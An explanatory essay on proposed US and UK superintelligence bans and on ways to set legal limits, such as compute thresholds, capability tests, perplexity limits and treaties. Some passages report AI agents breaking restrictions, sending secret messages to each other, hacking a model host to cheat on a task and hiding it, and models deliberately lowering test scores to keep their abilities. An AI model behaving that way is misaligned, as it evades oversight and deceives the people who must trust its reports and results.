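Colorado and the European Union wrote their AI laws for systems that companies were already selling, but in September 2026 legislators in Washington and London proposed bans on superintelligence, which nobody has built. Breese (2026) notes in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* that no country has a law aimed specifically at superintelligence, so either bill would be the first if it passed.

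*Superintelligence* usually means AI that surpasses artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason as well as a person. Not every politician uses the word this way, so a bill needs to define it. President Trump said in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

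### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, on 23 September. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill counts a system as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if it is poor at everything else.

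The sponsors first proposed a lower threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. Under that wording, a prosecutor could have argued that banned systems were already on sale, since today's models match people at many tasks. The later wording makes that argument harder, but a court would still have to decide which domains count and whether to compare the system with an average person or the best expert.

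The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. It would also immediately halt work on advanced AI, meaning systems that take 10^25 or more computing operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before a public release. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, and work with the State Department towards international agreements.

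People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes as forced dissolution.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies support it. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

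The condition for ending the pause is the weakest part of the design, because it depends on how quickly a government hires people. A Senate that refused to confirm the new secretary could keep the pause going for years. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts in weeks with people who would write loose rules.

### Banned traits that may already exist

S. 5493 bans superintelligence and six *precursor characteristics*, traits that the sponsors think could lead to it. Del Schlangen reported in the libertarian magazine Reason in November that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these traits, and that companies could not use such a system internally. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping people design nuclear, chemical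 or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

Schlangen's main objection is that today's models already have some of these traits, and that the sponsors have said so. In a September press release, they wrote that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. People could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill bans automating it to any degree. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

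If Schlangen is right, this part of the bill governs something already in wide use, so it is not an anticipatory rule. It is comparable to the Clean Air Act of 1970, but carmakers had time to prepare and could sell their existing cars in the meantime, whereas S. 5493 would make it a crime merely to possess a model with one of the traits.

The sponsors argue that a ban has to apply while people can still switch the machine off, because a court cannot enforce it against a machine that can overthrow the government. MPs who supported the 14-day rule on embryos made a similar argument for setting the limit before the dangerous stage.

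The sponsors also argue that the danger has begun. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet by themselves in July, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to a task they had been given, and that they tried to hide their cheating. On this view, the bill is needed because today's models already have the listed traits.

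This defence works for some of the traits. Helping someone design a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not superintelligence ever follows, so a law against it would make sense on its own. Automating research harms nobody directly and could speed up medicine, so a ban on it has to rest on a forecast. Yet it is the trait most closely tied to the fear that AI will improve itself beyond anyone's control. The bill also defines a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. That phrase by itself would cover better chips and better mathematics, so the definition depends almost entirely on the six listed traits to narrow it.

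Both sponsors of the narrower alternatives have singled out this trait. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna of California planned a broader AI bill with a temporary ban on recursive AI, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Casar said in November that he wanted a "skinny bill" on the same subject in the next Congress and hoped for some Republican votes. S. 5493 uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it, so a short bill would need to specify how much AI help is too much. METR's estimate suggests that this limit could be expressed as a number.

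### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September under a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" in Britain, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). In a speech for the bill, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, supporters compared such a system to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

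Three days later the campaign group ControlAI published a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

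The government refused. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He told an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there.

Copyright law is a poor substitute for a ban. It restricts copying, so a developer that bought licences for its training data could go ahead, and Parliament could relax copyright for reasons unrelated to safety. A British company could also run a system that someone else had trained abroad, which Sobel's bill would forbid. Narayan's point about infrastructure is a better argument for the bill than against it. Antarctica's mining ban was easy to agree on because nobody was mining there, and if nobody in Britain can build a superintelligence,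 a British ban would disrupt almost nothing, though it would also prevent little until that changed.

Parliament scheduled the second reading for Friday 13 November. Bills like Sobel's rarely become law unless the government gives them time. Enoch Powell's bill ran out of time in 1985.

### Counting computing power

Legislators can avoid arguing about what intelligence is by limiting the number of computing operations used to train a model. S. 5493 uses such a limit for its pause. Developers plan how many chips and days they will use, so they know the number of operations before training starts, and an inspector can check it roughly against the electricity bill. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, a standard chip from 2022, would perform 10^25 operations in about a month at 40% of full speed.

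The figure is a much weaker guide to what the finished model can do. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over two years, well under the limit. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations that performed about as well as rivals above the limit.

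A fixed limit also covers more ordinary work as computing gets cheaper. By the middle of 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models trained with more than 10^25 operations. So the same limit can be too loose for the most skilled developers and too strict for everyone else.

A developer can stay under the training limit on paper by training a small model on a large one's answers, continuing to train a model that another company has released for free, or using the extra computing when the model runs instead of when it trains. A law can count all of these, but each requires more records, and the simple number that made the rule attractive becomes a set of accounting rules.

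### Testing what a model can do

A limit on tested capabilities targets what people fear. The precursor traits in S. 5493 are limits of this kind, and evaluators already measure whether models can break into computer networks or help with dangerous biology. A law could make such a limit countable by naming the test, the pass mark and the people who run it. The bill sets no pass marks for its traits, so a model that bluffs a person at poker could count as having deceived a human.

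The larger problem is that the developer could game the tests, since it would want a low score. It could test carelessly, or train the model to refuse during tests while leaving the ability in place. In 2024 researchers at Apollo Research found that some models would lower their scores on their own. Several deliberately gave wrong answers in arithmetic when they learned that good results would lead the developer to remove some of their abilities.

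Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, opposes S. 5493 partly for this reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) calls the proposal naive about the difficulty of measuring AI and worries that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. He wrote on the day the sponsors announced the bill, before they released the text, but the introduced version does not settle how to measure human cognitive performance.

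### Limits on perplexity

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested another route, in which the AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

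As a yardstick they offered *perplexity*, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability for every word that could come next. If p is the probability that it gave to each word that really came, then over N words

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the three words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty about each word was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and as models have grown, better predictions have generally come with greater ability.

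Perplexity is easy to measure, because anyone with access to the model and the same passages will get the same result. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it far better at writing software without making it any better at predicting the next word.

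Kaplan's last point is the most damaging, because the limit would change how companies build AI without necessarily slowing them down. A company near its limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. It could train mostly on code and mathematics if the test passages came from novels, or measure perplexity after a step that makes the model's predictions less precise. Regulators could keep the passages secret and test several versions of each model, but perplexity would probably still work better as a warning sign alongside other tests than as a legal limit.

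### Laws that wait for an event

Legislators can also pass a rule now that takes effect only when a specified event happens. In 2005, South Dakota passed an abortion ban that would begin once the Supreme Court allowed it. By the time the court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, thirteen states had such laws. The event had clearly occurred, and several bans took effect within hours.

Laws that take effect only after a specified event pass easily because they burden no one at first, so a vote for one is weak evidence of support. The event has to be public and outside the control of the people who would lose from the law. The 1996 treaty against nuclear test explosions has never taken effect because 44 named states must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not. In the 1980s, carmakers lobbied for seat-belt laws in the hope of meeting a condition that would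 free them from fitting air bags.

AI companies have already made promises of this type. Sanders's Senate office quotes passages in which Meta said it would "stop development", OpenAI said it would "halt further development" and Anthropic said it would pause scaling or delay new models if their technology outran their safeguards. The office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to back up these promises. Each company decides for itself whether its technology has outrun its safeguards, and has a strong incentive to decide that it hasn't.

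Lawmakers could choose a better trigger. If an American pause began on the day China adopted an equivalent one, the United States would not be stopping alone, but China's government would control the date and might never act. A trigger based on harm, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills a given number of people, would be easy to measure, but it would take effect only after the disaster the law was meant to prevent. The announcement of AGI would be a very poor trigger, because developers could avoid it by not using the word.

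### Foreign competition and a draft treaty

Marcus accepts that AI may need a pause, perhaps of several years, and he wants a federal agency. He objects to a permanent ban by one country because he thinks it is guaranteed to leave the United States behind. Casar has acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump says that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

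The sponsors answer that the bill would direct the government to seek agreements with other states and to use export controls against those that refuse. Sanders has urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping, China's president, on limits that include a ban. The two sides disagree more deeply about whether the first country to build a superintelligence would control it. If it would, a country that abstains gives its rival an enormous advantage, but if nobody could control it, the winner gains nothing and even a ban in one country may help by delaying a superintelligence. Neither side can prove its answer, but the second view is now common enough inside the AI companies that their employees are signing statements about it.

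A ban by one country can be useful. The American ban on CFC sprays later helped persuade DuPont to support a worldwide limit, though selling fewer aerosols for a few years was a small sacrifice. The gas declaration of 1899 is closer to what the bill's critics fear, since it stopped binding its members once a non-member joined their war.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations. That limit is a tenth of the figure in S. 5493 and about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4 in 2022. The coalition would also ban research that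 brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify.

Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s in a facility that inspectors can monitor. The limit is sixteen because that many H100s, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, would need about two years of running nonstop at full speed to reach 10^24 operations. Someone could hide many such groups and link them, but training across slow connections is awkward, and buying hundreds of chips is hard to conceal if the few factories that make them report their customers.

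The institute thought in 2025 that its proposed treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once, but it conceded that the political will did not exist. It also conceded that better training methods could weaken the treaty, a defect shared by any limit on computing. A worse defect is that the treaty asks governments to police ideas, which is harder than counting chips in a warehouse because nobody can inspect researchers' notebooks in every country.

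### The historical conditions

Six conditions recur in the cases where an early rule lasted. S. 5493 contains three separate restrictions, and they fare quite differently.

| Condition | Ban on superintelligence | Ban on precursor traits | Pause at 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few owners | Met | Absent | Absent |
| A countable line | Absent | Partly met | Met |
| Substitutes | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
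| Verification | Absent | Partly met | Partly met |
| Revision | Absent | Absent | Partly met |
| A stake for the regulated | Absent | Absent | Partly met |

Nobody owns a superintelligence, so a ban on it would take nothing away from anyone today, as with Antarctic minerals. The comparison makes the ban look a little easier than it would be, because no company had already spent billions working toward mining in Antarctica, whereas AI companies have investors who expect them to keep going, and they sell a product at every stage. The other two restrictions would affect models that people already use. A supporter could reply that the few companies working at the frontier are easier to supervise than Colorado's employers and hospitals, and that there will be more of these companies every year Congress waits.

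A developer could always argue that its system is not superintelligent by pointing to domains where people still do better. Mary Warnock wanted to rule out this sort of defence in embryo research. A limit on computing power would rule it out, but computing power is only loosely related to the danger. The precursor traits fall in between, because evaluators can test for some of them but the law sets no threshold scores.

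Other rules were easier to accept because substitutes existed. Dazzlers do much of a blinding laser's job, and CFC makers had other chemicals to develop. Casar expects AI to bring medical breakthroughs and stresses that his bill would not pause every system. Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre that would let developers keep building narrow tools and systems well behind the frontier. These may be enough for a hospital. But a government that believes superintelligence will decide who dominates the world has no substitute in narrow tools, so the comparison with blinding lasers does not hold there.

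Regulators could verify a pause on large training runs at home, because the data centres are conspicuous and the companies would need charters. They would find it harder to check what a company does with a model it never releases. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to learn what its own agents were doing, so a visiting inspector could easily miss such activity. No treaty yet allows anyone to inspect a foreign data centre. Khanna has called for a deal with China on basic inspections, which would be a start.

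Under S. 5493, the new department could rewrite its own rules for advanced AI, much as the Montreal Protocol's members kept changing their limits, but only Congress could lift the ban on superintelligence. This roughly follows the British law on embryos, which lets officials revise the details but leaves the main limit to the legislature. Marcus would rather let developers build more powerful systems once they have shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they can control them. That would give developers a goal and let the law adapt if researchers solved the problem of control. The sponsors could fairly answer that a mistake might be impossible to undo, and that an authority able to grant permission will face enormous pressure to do so.

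The regulated companies have the least reason to defend the bill. A charter could give them more, as licences did for British embryo researchers and selling substitutes did for DuPont, particularly if it kept newcomers out. The charter would be worth much less to a company if the precursor ban made its best models illegal. Some of the industry wants limits, provided they also bind its rivals. Cappelletti lists Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk of xAI among the leaders who have called for more government oversight. The limits Altman and Brockman proposed would let a company go further each time it showed that its safeguards worked. That is closer than anything in S. 5493 to the bargain British scientists accepted in 1990.
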